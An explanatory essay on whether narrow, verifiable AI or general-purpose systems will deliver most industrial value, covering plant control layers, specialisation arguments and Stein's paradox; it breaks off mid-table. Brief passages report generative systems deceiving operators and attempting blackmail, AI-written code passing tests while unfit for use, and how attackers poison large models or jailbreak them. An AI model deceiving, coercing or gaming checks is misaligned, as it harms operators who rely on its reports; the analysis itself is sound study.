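# Can Narrow, Deterministic and Verifiable AI Deliver Most Industrial Value? The Argument and the Case of SHRDLU

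## What the question means and how a plant is controlled

Industrial artificial intelligence (AI) consists of programs that measure, predict, schedule and adjust what happens in refineries, power stations, factories and waterworks. Most of these programs do one job each. Companies can now also buy general-purpose systems, chiefly large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it) and agents, which use such models to work out the steps towards a goal stated in ordinary language. The question is whether industry needs general-purpose systems to get most of the value AI can offer, or whether special-purpose systems, whose behaviour engineers can predict and check, would do nearly as well.

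In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) argue that specialised systems serve industry better and more securely than general-purpose ones, especially when their makers specify exactly what each system must do. Others expect general-purpose systems to create most of the value because they think the work not yet automated can't be specified in advance. A third position is to use general systems to help design and program the equipment, and narrow systems to run it. An early test case for this dispute is SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd wrote between 1968 and 1970 that carried out typed English instructions in a simulated world of toy blocks.

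The answer matters for safety. If narrow systems yield most of the value, a company gives up little by keeping general agents away from its valves and circuit breakers. Otherwise, it has a commercial reason to let those agents control its equipment, and safety then depends on how far anyone can trust them. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) ranks agents by how much they can change their surroundings, and reserves the top rank for systems with comprehensive control of a physical environment, such as controllers of critical infrastructure.

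Governments have begun to advise on this. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies discuss the computers and networks that monitor and drive physical equipment. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of this equipment when no human is in the loop, and say operators should almost certainly not use language models for safety decisions. They cite weaknesses such as fabricated answers and slow responses, but do not estimate what a plant would lose by following the advice, which is what the three positions disagree about.

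### Five properties that come apart

People who favour the older kind of automation tend to praise it as narrow, deterministic, inspectable, verifiable and non-agentic, as though these five separate qualities were one. A narrow system offers its users a small, stated set of tasks, however complex it is inside. A deterministic system gives the same output whenever its input and internal state are the same. An inspectable system lets a person read why it did what it did. A system is verifiable if someone can prove or exhaustively check a stated property of its behaviour, for instance that it never opens a certain valve beyond 80%. A non-agentic system lacks agency, which means choosing and carrying out a sequence of actions towards a goal without step-by-step instruction.

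| System | Narrow | Deterministic | Inspectable | Verifiable | Non-agentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat-like loop | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Neural-network controller with frozen weights | yes | yes | no | in part | yes |
| Chess engine | yes | usually | in part | in part | no |
| Language model without random sampling | no | in principle | no | hardly | yes, until it has tools |

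Only the thermostat has all five. A neural-network controller computes a valve position from sensor readings using many numerical weights learned in training. Once engineers freeze the weights, the same readings always produce the same position, but nobody can tell from the weights why given readings produce a given position. How much engineers can prove about the result depends on the network and the property they want to prove.

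A chess engine only plays chess, and a programmer can check that it makes only legal moves, yet it plans long sequences of moves towards a win with no one directing it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade AlphaGo, a similar program that plays Go, at level 3 of 5 for autonomy and level 1 of 5 for generality. They give ChatGPT-3.5 a 2 for autonomy and a 3 for generality. These grades are judgements rather than measurements, but they are enough to show that a narrower system can be more autonomous than a more general one.

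The language model is the most instructive row. Engineers usually build randomness into such models, as CISA notes, so the same prompt does not always produce the same reply. If an engineer instead has the model always pick the most likely next word, its output repeats, provided the hardware does its arithmetic in the same order each time. This model would satisfy a purchaser who asked only for "deterministic AI", but the purchaser would gain little. Determinism lets an engineer replay a fault, but it does not show how the model will respond to an untried prompt, and untried inputs are the main concern in a plant.

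Whether something counts as an agent depends partly on the definition, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collect seven. The oldest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives through sensors and acts through effectors, which would include the thermostat. A 2023 definition requires actions that keep contributing to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance, so it excludes the thermostat. The stricter definition fits the dispute better. Agency also depends on what surrounds a model, since the same language model has far more of it once a developer connects it to tools and lets it act repeatedly.

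### Two ways to count generality

"Narrow" needs a more careful definition than the other terms because people measure generality in two ways. The European Union's AI Act defines it by purpose, so a system with more uses is more general. El-Mhamdi and colleagues object that no one can say what counts as one use. If a social media company uses a language model to translate messages, the use could be "social media", "translation" or just "predicting the next word". On the broadest reading, the model looks very general, but an encryption algorithm should then look even more general.

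They prefer to count the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform, and they estimate that number from the functions in its programming interface. They admit that this measure is not fully rigorous, and it works poorly for language models. A model may offer a single function, which continues whatever text the user supplies. Counting functions would make the model narrow, even though the range of tasks users can request through that function is about as wide as software allows. It is better to count requests, because a request that nobody foresaw is also one that nobody tested. In what follows, a general-purpose system is therefore one that users can ask to do a large, open-ended range of tasks, whatever its interface looks like.

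This definition does not depend on size, so a recommendation program with trillions of parameters is narrow if it only makes recommendations. Generality also comes in degrees. *Characterizing AI Agents* puts a Waymo driverless car at level 2, for mastery of a set of closely related tasks. A later survey, *Defining AI Agents* (2026), repeats the earlier authors' objection to sorting systems into just "narrow" and "general".

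### The layers of a plant

A chemical plant may have thousands of measurements and control loops. In principle, one computer could use every measurement to calculate the best position for every valve. In *Plant-Wide Control Approach*, Skogestad (2011) thinks it is safe to assume that no normal-sized chemical plant will ever work this way, because simple controllers that each handle a few variables do an acceptable job with much less modelling and tuning. Engineers instead arrange these controllers in layers. The slower layers handle the broad decisions and send setpoints, or target values, to the faster layers below.

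Sensors and actuators are at the bottom. Sensors turn a temperature, pressure or flow into a signal, and actuators, such as valves and motors, change these quantities. PERA, the Purdue Enterprise Reference Architecture for laying out plant computing, gives the example of a meter that samples the flow of a boiler's feedwater as often as is practical. The meter's task is easy to specify in full with a range, an accuracy and a form of signal.

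Next comes feedback control. A controller is a device or program that reads sensors and sets actuators to keep a process where it should be, and in the feedwater example it acts twice a second. It subtracts the measured flow from the setpoint to get an error, e, moves the valve so as to shrink the error, and measures again. A thermostat does this crudely by switching the heat on or off. The usual industrial method is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which calculates the actuator's position as

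u = K₁·e + K₂·∫e dt + K₃·de/dt

The proportional term responds to the present error. The integral term accumulates past error and keeps adjusting the output until no steady offset remains. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing and damps the movement. An engineer tunes the three constants. Loops can also be nested, so that a controller for the boiler's water level sets the target for the flow controller.

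Many such loops run on programmable logic controllers, rugged computers that repeatedly read their inputs, execute a short program and set their outputs. OPC Foundation's *ISA-95*, a summary of a standard for linking plant and business systems, lists response times below a second for this layer. An engineer can specify the task almost completely with a setpoint, permitted limits and a required speed of response. The process itself remains uncertain because pipes foul and valves stick.

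The safety function is separate from these loops. Its only job is to bring the plant to a safe state when a limit is crossed, and it has milliseconds or at most seconds to act. Its specification is short, but writing it requires knowing the plant very well, and a safe state need not mean switching everything off. In PERA's *Lessons Learned for AI in Plants*, Gary Rathwell, an engineer with more than 40 years in plant automation, describes a high-pressure polyethylene reactor from around 1980. If the main control failed, no operator could react fast enough to prevent a release that was known to break windows a mile away, and a plain "kill switch" would probably have destroyed the compressor house and killed everyone inside. The engineers instead wrote automatic sequences that detected the state of the plant and then ramped down, held or resumed circulation.

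Above the basic loops, supervisory control works over minutes and adjusts their setpoints. Its more elaborate form is model predictive control (MPC). The controller holds a mathematical model of the process and uses it to predict how the next several moves would play out. It then searches for the moves that minimise a cost, typically

Σ(predicted value − setpoint)² + λ·Σ(change in actuator)²

while it keeps every temperature, flow and pressure within its limits. Here λ sets how heavily to penalise abrupt movement. The controller makes only the first move of the plan, takes fresh measurements and solves the whole problem again. This suits processes in which each valve disturbs several variables at once, or in which operators know of some coming change.

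Better control at this layer saves money directly. Skogestad (2017), in *Economic Plantwide Control*, gives the example of a product that must be at least 95% pure. With a measurement error of 1 percentage point and 2 points of variation from imperfect control, the plant has to aim for 98%, and uses extra energy to exceed the required purity. If the controller halves the variation, the target can fall to 97%.

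How far to go with MPC is disputed. Skogestad writes in his lecture notes, *Plantwide process control*, that MPC is still used mostly in large refineries and petrochemical plants and has not come close to replacing PID, though some in the 1990s expected it to. He is not neutral, having spent decades on simpler designs. His favourite illustration is a marathon runner, who cannot compute the best effort for each stretch of road but does nearly as well by keeping a steady heart rate, which adjusts the effort for hills without a model of them.

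Optimisation runs about hourly for part of the plant and daily for the whole site. It aims to minimise the cost of feed and energy minus the value of the products, while staying within the plant's limits. This objective is easy to state precisely, but that doesn't guarantee a precise model of the plant, which is the difficult part. Even for two distillation columns in series, Skogestad finds eight different combinations of limits that bind at the optimum, depending on the feed rate and the price of energy.

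Scheduling decides what to make, when and on which equipment, over days and weeks. Company-wide plans change weekly, monthly or quarterly. *The Control and Optimization Hierarchy*, a textbook chapter, notes that planners often use linear programming, a method for finding the best plan when costs and limits are all proportional to quantities. The specification is formal but incomplete. Rathwell recalls refinery planning programs of the early 1970s that occupied a corporate mainframe for nearly an hour, and a simple data error could be expensive. The people who had previously drawn up the schedules by hand reviewed the results and rejected the implausible ones. They evidently knew what made a schedule workable in ways that no one had put into the program.

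Maintenance moves at a similar pace or slower. In the feedwater example, monthly totals from the flow meter help planners time inspections of the heater. Parts of the job are easy to specify. CISA gives a hypothetical case in which an operator wants 30 days' warning of generator failures, with targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. But no one can list beforehand the steps for finding out why a particular generator is vibrating and deciding what to do about it with the spare parts in the store.

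Engineering work, which includes designing the layers themselves, is the least specified of all and may take months or years. Alan Foss, a chemical engineer, complained in 1973 that theory gave little guidance on which variables to measure, which inputs to adjust and how to link them. By 2011 Skogestad had worked on a systematic procedure for some 25 years and hoped to have a final version by about 2025. In later lecture notes he still concedes that one step, finding the plant's degrees of freedom and its best operating point, is usually not easy and often relies on insight into the process.

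El-Mhamdi and colleagues favour specification wherever it is possible, but say it sometimes fails because a full description of the task may be impossibly long or the people concerned may disagree about what they want. Both problems are rare in a flow loop but common in an engineering office. Current uses of AI largely fit this pattern. According to CISA, predictive machine-learning models typically work in the layers from field devices up to site-wide supervision, while language models typically sit in the business networks above, where they may use data exported from the plant.

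## The case that specialised systems are enough

Supporters of specialised systems argue that a system built for one job does it at least as well as a general one and is easier to secure and check, and that a collection of such systems can cover most of what industry needs. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also argue that the EU's AI Act wrongly restricts some specialised models more than models sold as general. They compare this to giving a general practitioner more freedom than an ophthalmologist to operate on an eye.

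### Human reasons for disliking narrow work

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that the usual objection to specialisation, which comes from factory work, doesn't apply to software. They accept the findings behind it. In the 1950s the sociologist Georges Friedmann described assembly-line jobs as "work in crumbs", and later researchers linked very narrow jobs to boredom and lost motivation. But an algorithm does not get bored, and on the view El-Mhamdi and colleagues adopt, nobody has a moral duty to protect it.

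This reply addresses boredom, but the authors also say that extreme division of labour on the assembly line left workers unable to plan for unexpected events. Machines can have the same weakness, which engineers call brittleness, when they fail sharply on inputs slightly outside those they were built for. The authors describe this problem using hypertelia, a biological term for the growth of an organ to the point where it hinders the animal, such as a deer's overly heavy antlers. Similarly, a tool that fits one setting too closely may stop working in any other. The authors give no test for how narrow is too narrow, and they do not say who, or which program, should choose each part's speciality.

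### Smaller targets for attackers

Developers currently make general systems by training very large models on text from across the web. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that the size of these models, the length of their inputs and the mixture in their training data all help attackers.

Larger models are harder to defend against poisoning, in which an attacker slips harmful examples into the training data. The main defence is to discard examples that look unusual, but honest examples also look unusual when a model has many parameters. In a simplified calculation, each honest example pulls each of n parameters away from the average by a typical amount σ, independently of the others, so its total distance from the average is about σ√n. An attacker can put all of that distance into one harmful direction without looking more unusual than an honest example. With 100 parameters, the attacker can push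 ten times as hard in that direction as a typical honest example, and with a million parameters, a thousand times as hard. Privacy is also harder to protect in larger models, because the leading way to hide any one person's data is to add random noise to every parameter at each update.

Long inputs give an attacker more room for jailbreaking, which means writing an input that makes a model ignore its safety instructions. A controller that reads one flow measurement twice a second gives an attacker far less room. An engineer can also spot a training entry that doesn't belong more easily in a set of pump records than in a crawl of the web, where almost anything could plausibly belong.

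These are arguments against size, long inputs and data of unknown origin, which often accompany generality but are not the same thing. A recommendation program with trillions of parameters is narrow but still an enormous target, and according to the paper, fake accounts have gained great influence over what such programs show people. Many industrial models are small and learn from a plant's own records, so they would get most of the security benefit. A company that replaced its chatbot with a huge single-purpose network would get much less. It might also lose accuracy. The paper concedes that learning from pooled data can reduce average error, citing a statistical result called Stein's paradox.

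### Separate modules with limited access

The argument from software engineering, which doesn't depend on size, starts with how programmers divide large systems into modules. Each module has a defined job and a limited number of ways to use it, so a team can test it, replace it or even prove it correct without touching the rest. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Its job is so narrow that researchers have been able to study it thoroughly for decades, and nearly all complex modern software relies on it.

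When a module has a defined job, engineers can also tell which permissions it needs, and under the principle of least privilege they should grant no others. A model that only makes predictions needs its input data and a processor, so it should have no access to the internet, the file system, a webcam or a keyboard. If an attacker takes it over, the damage stays within those limits. Engineers can restrict a general model in the same way, but people value a general assistant because they can ask it for anything, so it is hard to know which permissions it will never need.

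Modules also let a company keep spare versions from different makers, so that one bug does not disable them all. Standards bodies such as the World Wide Web Consortium help by specifying how different products connect. The paper contrasts this with the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's cloud email, in which attackers compromised several US institutions. It argues that Microsoft had connected its services so closely that the breach may have endangered all its customers, including those who used only some of the services.

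A module with limited access can still cause harm, because other parts of the system act on its output. If a program sends a language model's replies as emails without checking them, an attacker can use the model to spread a spam worm. Likewise, a demand-forecasting module with no access to any valve can still move valves if the optimiser that controls them relies on its forecasts. Testing modules one at a time also misses how they interact. Two temperature controllers may each work well alone but push each other into oscillation when installed on neighbouring equipment.

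### Specification, and what to do without it

A small job is easier to describe exactly, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues think much of the value of specialisation comes from this. One way to enforce a description is a type system, a programming language's rules for what kinds of data each part of a program may accept and return. If a function accepts only pressures, the compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, can reject any program that passes that function a temperature. The programmer learns of the mistake before the software reaches a plant. Richer type systems can prove more demanding properties of a program.

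Learned systems rarely allow this, because no one has written down the rule that the network should follow. The authors suggest that this may be why developers so often call the errors of generative systems "hallucinations" instead of bugs. They see some promise in verifiable computing, in which a computer attaches a short cryptographic proof to its answer to show that it did the calculation correctly. A company could use this to prove that it trained a model only on legally obtained data, without disclosing the data. But the proof doesn't show that the model's answer is a good one. If a badly trained model recommends a dangerous pressure, the proof will confirm only that the model recommended it.

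The authors admit that some tasks are too complex to specify. They treat a specification as a program that checks whether another program is acceptable, and note that for many tasks, researchers conjecture that even the shortest such program would be at least a million lines long. Their main example of a task too disputed to specify is deciding which posts a social network should remove.

Their answer is specified governance, which means stating who decides and by what procedure when no one can state the right output. Courts already work like this. Nobody can write down the correct punishment for every convicted person, so constitutions set out how to make and change the law. Their software example is WeBuildAI, which helps choose who receives food donations. Donors, recipients, volunteers and the non-profit organisation all have some voting power, and each can either write a model of their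 own preferences or let the software learn one.

This works much better for settling disagreements than for handling complexity. A plant's owners, workers and neighbours could vote on how much extra fuel cost to accept for lower emissions, and engineers could put the result into the optimiser. But a vote cannot establish why a generator is vibrating. A good procedure for choosing what a system should do also does not prove that the system will do it.

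### Many services in place of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) takes the idea of separate modules much further. He proposes comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a large collection of task-focused systems that together could match the abilities of a superintelligent machine. He argues that the research and development that produces AI systems consists of tasks, so AI can automate it piece by piece. Eventually, developing new services would itself be a service, and a customer with a new need could order a system to meet it.

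This would make the collection as flexible as artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a single system able to do nearly any intellectual work a person can. In his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) wrote, "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI". He concludes that general agents offer no compelling value, since customers want services and can get them without such an agent. He extends this argument to engineering design, the least specified layer of a plant. He argues that a large design job breaks down into distinct subtasks that don't resemble the work of an agent, and that human oversight adds value to the job.

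Drexler puts less emphasis on specification than El-Mhamdi and colleagues (2025) do. In his view, a system can stay focused on one task without a formal statement of it. His example is translation, which benefits from broad knowledge of the world. El-Mhamdi and colleagues list translation among the tasks that are extremely hard to specify, but a translation service still only translates. Such services are narrow, yet nobody can verify that their output is right.

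He also denies that a system of services amounts to one agent pursuing one goal, even if each service has its own goal. A standard example from voting theory shows how this is possible. Suppose three services rank three operating plans for a plant, A, B and C. The production service prefers A to B to C, the energy service prefers B to C to A, and the maintenance service prefers C to A to B. By majority vote, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The group has no consistent ranking, so it does not maximise any single quantity.

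A group of AI services without a consistent goal can still act. For example, one service might detect a fall in output, another work out a remedy, another order the parts and another change the setpoints. Each service is narrow, but together they have agency because nobody directs each step. Drexler lists the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour as a subject for further study, and he warns that AI services could make dangerous agents easier to build. A company that buys only narrow tools therefore still needs to control how its staff connect them.

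### Whether specialists perform better

Safety aside, specialised systems might do better work. El-Mhamdi and colleagues begin with Adam Smith's pin factory, where workers divided the making of a pin into 18 operations and each further division raised output. Smith's explanation was that the tasks became simpler, workers lost less time and managers could control the pace. These reasons are largely about people, since a worker loses time putting down one tool and picking up another, while a computer can switch tasks almost at once. Software may therefore avoid the drawbacks that specialisation has for people, but it also misses some of the benefits.

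David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage transfers more easily to AI, because he applied it to countries. Suppose a general system can either inspect ten welds or write ten reports in an hour, while a narrow one can inspect eight welds and do nothing else. Each weld the general system inspects means one fewer report, so the company should give the welds to the narrow system, even though it is slower. But this assumes that the general system's time is scarce. If the company can cheaply run a second copy, it will compare the two systems' prices per weld.

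The same paper also reports economic evidence for combining tasks. Economists have argued that companies take over their suppliers and distributors when information is poor, transactions are costly or contracts are hard to specify. A study of the chemical industry supported the first two explanations, and a study of Swiss electricity companies found that such integration improved the coordination of investment and reduced financial risk. Merging companies is only loosely comparable to merging programs, but the contract explanation suggests that combining tasks is most attractive where they are hardest to specify.

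In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) give a technical reason to expect specialised systems to outperform general ones. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no learning method is best for every possible problem. Suppose a program has ten readings from a machine and must guess whether the next will be high or low. If every possible sequence is equally likely, no method can beat chance. A method does better only by assuming something about the machine, and it does worse wherever that assumption is false. They add that training one network on several tasks can make it worse at some of them, an effect called negative transfer.

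Their main example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. It made large gains because it was designed and trained for that task alone. They doubt that a system asked to both predict protein structures and fold laundry would beat a specialised system at either task.

The theorem offers less support than it seems to. It averages over all possible problems, most of which contain no pattern, whereas pumps, compressors and turbines obey the same physics. The paper accepts that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure, and that a broad model might match a specialist if it specialised internally, such as by sending different queries to different parts of its network. Such a model would still be general-purpose in the sense that matters here, because users could ask it for almost anything.

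Goldfeder and colleagues also want something different from a fixed controller. They would judge AI by how fast it learns new tasks, and they hope for systems that can learn to outdo people at anything useful. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected to their premise that human intelligence isn't general. Both say this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. A plant manager could accept either view, since a plant has a limited number of tasks and the manager needs to know how well, and how cheaply, a system does each one.

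### AlphaFold, Waymo and the value of being narrow

The best-known recent version of the argument is a newspaper essay by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models. *Chatbots are a waste of AI's real potential* (Marcus, 2025) describes the largest AI companies as racing to build AGI that could answer nearly any question. In *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, Marcus urges them to "concentrate on narrow, specialized A.I. tools engineered for particular problems", and gives Waymo's driverless cars and Google DeepMind's work as good examples. He also cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which 95% of companies that ran AI pilots found little or no return. That figure doesn't compare the pilots with narrow tools, so it can't show that the companies would have earned more from those.

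In *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything*, Goforth reproduces Marcus's safety argument. Marcus says that companies cannot guarantee that generative systems will follow their safety instructions, and that researchers have recorded such systems deceiving their operators and attempting blackmail. He says AlphaFold and Waymo's driving software won't misbehave in those ways because they operate within much narrower limits.

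This argument is convincing about blackmail, since a program that outputs only protein structures has no means of threatening anyone, but it does not rule out ordinary mistakes. Both systems learned from data, and neither has a formal proof that its output is correct. A biologist can test a predicted structure in a laboratory before relying on it, but a car acts on its predictions immediately. Marcus himself once called edge cases, situations that drivers rarely meet, a serious and unsolved problem for self-driving cars.

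One of his experiments shows that even an extremely narrow system can fail on untried inputs. He told Communications of the ACM that in 1998 he trained small neural networks only to repeat a number. All the numbers he gave them were even and written in binary. The networks could repeat some even numbers they hadn't seen, but they failed systematically on odd ones. Every even number in binary ends in 0, so the networks had never had to produce a 1 in the last place. A buyer who knew only that the networks had one simple job would have had no reason to expect this failure.

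Waymo's software also chooses its own sequence of actions on the way to a destination, which makes it a narrow agent. Marcus's examples are therefore good evidence that narrow systems can be valuable and avoid certain kinds of misconduct, but not that valuable systems can be inspectable, verifiable or free of agency.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes that developers avoid systems that are autonomous, general and highly intelligent all at once. A company could still use a skilled, autonomous driving system, because it is narrow, or let a general model advise its engineers, as long as the model did not act alone. The proposal rules out much less than a preference for narrow tools would, but it is harder to enforce after a sale, because a customer can make a general model more autonomous by connecting it to tools.

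### Choosing a narrow tool where one will do

Relins and Birks (2026) recommend using a narrow tool wherever one can address the problem and the organisation has the data, methods and expertise to build it. Where no such tool is viable, they say the organisation should record why, so that it adopts a general system out of necessity and not just convenience. Their paper, *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, is a preprint about British policing that has not yet been peer reviewed.

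They argue that building a narrow tool requires much of the safety work, because its makers have to define the task, collect examples of correct answers and measure the errors. The makers can then also check whether some groups of people suffer more errors than others. Other organisations with the same task can use the findings. With a language model, a new application takes only a prompt, so an organisation can skip all of this. They add that an organisation that does try to measure performance may get misleading results, citing Rein's 2025 finding that code written by general models often passed automatic tests but was still unfit for use.

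They also doubt that human review can compensate for this. An officer can weigh a risk score against facts that the model lacked, but can find the mistakes in a fluent report only by working out the correct analysis, which is the work the system was supposed to save. An engineer reading a language model's account of a compressor fault would face the same problem. But the engineer can see whether the repair stops the compressor vibrating, a check that the officer may lack.

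Relins and Birks would treat an entire chain as general-purpose when judging its safety if a general model performs any step. Suppose a language model reads handwritten maintenance notes and fills in a form for a narrow program that predicts failures. If the model misreads the age of a bearing, the prediction may be wrong no matter how carefully engineers have tested the predictor. El-Mhamdi and colleagues put more weight on checking what passes between modules. Such a check would catch a bearing recorded as 900 years old, but would miss one recorded as nine years old instead of six. Relins and Birks' stricter rule is therefore reasonable for judging the accuracy of the prediction, even if a separate safety function limits the physical harm that a wrong prediction can cause.

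Relins and Birks acknowledge that narrow tools also have a poor record in criminal justice. They argue that one advantage of such tools is that they take so much time, money and skill to build that regulators and auditors can realistically keep up. A company would see the same delay as a drawback, and would face it again for each task it wanted to automate. Relins and Birks would also have the police pause operational use of general models until researchers have tested them on specific police tasks. Waiting could be expensive. They cite a government review that puts the unrealised savings from fully digitising British public services at more than £45 billion a year, although only part of that would come from general-purpose AI.

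The authors also concede that in many cases a narrow tool will not be viable, because the training data doesn't exist, the task is too new or development would cost too much. They don't estimate how many, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues don't estimate the share of industrial work that specialised systems could cover. A company loses little by preferring narrow tools if that share is large, but if it is small, the company must either use a general system for the rest or leave that work to its staff.

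## The case that general-purpose systems will create most of the value

People who expect general-purpose systems to create most of the value think that narrow tools would leave much industrial work undone, because many tasks are too small to justify the cost of dedicated software and many others can't be predicted. They also think that a model trained on many tasks will often do each one better than a model trained on that task alone, and that buyers will come to prefer systems that can take action over those that only give advice.

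### Learning from many tasks

Researchers call it transfer when training on some tasks improves a model's performance on another. Much of the enthusiasm for general models comes from scaling laws, the related observation that a model's errors fall fairly predictably as its developers add data, parameters and computing power. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that these laws have some theoretical backing, though they note that critics have disputed them.

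One of the more careful tests of transfer comes from robotics. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a team at Toyota Research Institute trained a model on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations, drawn from public data and more than 500 of the team's own tasks. The team then fine-tuned the model by training it further on demonstrations of a single task, and compared it with a model trained from scratch on that task. The comparison included 1,800 trials on real robots, run by people who did not know which model was in control.

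In simulation, the fine-tuned models needed less than 30% of the demonstrations to match the single-task ones. On one real job, laying a breakfast table, a fine-tuned model given 15% of the demonstrations beat a single-task model given all of them. When demonstrations of the new task were scarce, performance rose steadily as the earlier training included more tasks. A factory that has to collect new demonstrations every few months because its products change would save a lot of work.

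However, broad training was not enough by itself. Without fine-tuning, the general model was no better overall than the single-task models in simulation. It was worse on real robots in ordinary conditions, although the team later found a data-processing error that may have contributed. The team also suggests that someone with plenty of demonstrations of the task may not need as much broad training. A fine-tuned model that does one job is a narrow system, so these results support general training more than general-purpose products.

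### Stein's paradox and the safety-critical unit

El-Mhamdi and colleagues connect the benefits of pooled data to Stein's paradox, which the statistician Charles Stein discovered in 1955. Suppose an engineer measures how far a tank's level, a pump's vibration and a reactor's pressure are above their usual values. The engineer scales the readings so that the random error in each has a variance of 1, and gets 1, 2 and 2. The obvious estimate of each true value is the reading itself. The James-Stein method instead multiplies all three readings by the same factor:

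c = 1 − (variance ÷ sum of squared readings) = 1 − 1/(1² + 2² + 2²) = 1 − 1/9 ≈ 0.89

The new estimates are 0.89, 1.78 and 1.78. Whatever the true values are, this method has a lower expected total squared error than the raw readings. This is strange because the three quantities need not be related. *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, by Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, repeats an example in which statisticians estimate the abilities of 18 baseball players together with the share of foreign cars in Chicago, and still do better by shrinking all the estimates.

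The improvement may be slight. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, give a formula for the most error the method can be expected to make. For three quantities shrunk towards zero, it is

3 − 1/(1 + sum of squared true values)

while the raw readings have an expected total error of 3. If all the true values are zero, the expected error falls to 2. If they are 1, 2 and 2, the formula guarantees only 2.9.

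The theorem also covers only the total. The error on any one quantity may rise, as it does with these invented true values:

| Machine | Reading | Shrunk estimate | True value | Squared error of reading | Squared error of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 1 | 0.89 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Pump | 2 | 1.78 | 1.4 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Reactor | 2 | 1.78 | 2.4 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Total | | | | 0.77 | 0.68 |

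The total error falls, but the error for the reactor more than doubles. That error is also in the dangerous direction, because the new estimate puts the pressure even further below its true value.

Efron and Morris calculate that with 18 quantities, the method's expected error for a single one can be as much as 4.6 times that of the raw reading, so a poor estimate isn't just bad luck in one set of readings. They tried the method on the batting averages of 18 baseball players early in the 1970 season. It cut the total squared error in predicting the rest of the season from 17.56 to 5.01, but it did worse for three players. One was Roberto Clemente, whom they had included because he was unusually good. His early average was .400, the method shrank it to .290, and he hit .346 over the rest of the season. When they limited how far the method could move any one estimate, it gave him .351. Their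 chosen limit reduced the greatest expected error for a single player from 4.6 to 1.52 times that of the raw average and kept 80% of the method's overall advantage.

A safety-critical reactor is in Clemente's position if it behaves differently from the rest of the plant. An engineer who compares models by their average error across the plant could choose one that is worse on the reactor. It would be safer to test the reactor's estimates separately, and either base them only on the reactor's own data or limit how much data from the rest of the plant can change them. The theorem doesn't guarantee that pooling reduces the error on each subset of the data, although El-Mhamdi and colleagues word it as though it does.

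Large trained models can show the same pattern for different reasons. Toyota's fine-tuned models beat the single-task ones on average, but one of them did much worse at turning a cup upside down. In 89 of 200 simulated attempts, the robot never left its starting position.

The paradox holds even for unrelated quantities, so it also can't show that a model learns anything about pumps from data on reactors. Evidence for transfer has to come from experiments like Toyota's.

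### Sutton's historical argument

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a program by trial, error and reward), argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that the history of AI favours general methods. According to Sutton, researchers have repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their programs. This always helps at first, he writes, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough eventually comes from methods that use more computing power. The two he considers most important are search, in which a program tries out many possibilities, and learning.

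His examples come from four fields. The program that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. Go followed the same course 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers once designed programs to look for edges and simple shapes, but later replaced them with neural networks that learn what to look for.

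Sutton's lesson, though, is about how to build a system, not how many jobs it should do. The 1997 program used a general method but could only play chess. A company could accept the lesson and still train a separate model for each machine. The lesson favours general-purpose systems mainly where a plant has too few records of its own to use the available computing power, because a developer can add data from elsewhere.

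It also applies less well where trial and error is expensive. A Go program can lose millions of games without damaging anything, but engineers can't learn from repeated reactor failures unless they have an accurate simulation. Sutton is also writing about the long run, which he describes as slightly longer than a typical research project. An owner who needs a return within three years may be satisfied with the short-term benefit of built-in knowledge.

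### Spreading the cost over many small tasks

Developers used to train each model to do one thing well. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, an article in Communications of the ACM, describes how this changed with models such as GPT, which users can configure for many purposes that the developers did not train them for. It compares AI's new role to electricity's, as a general-purpose technology that supports applications across the economy. Earlier methods took a lot of work for each application. People had to write an expert system's rules by hand, and later machine-learning programs still needed people to turn raw data into suitable inputs, for example by recording that a scan showed "inflammation".

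Suppose a manufacturer has 3,000 small office and engineering tasks, such as matching supplier certificates to orders, and automating each one would be worth $20,000. A bespoke tool costs $50,000 per task. A general system costs $6 million to install across the company, plus an amount per task to set it up and check its work.

| Approach | Shared cost | Cost per task | Total cost | Total value | Net gain |
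|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke tools | none | $50,000 | $150 million | $60 million | −$90 million |
| General system, light checking | $6 million | $5,000 | $21 million | $60 million | $39 million |
| General system, heavy checking | $6 million | $18,000 | $60 million | $60 million | zero |

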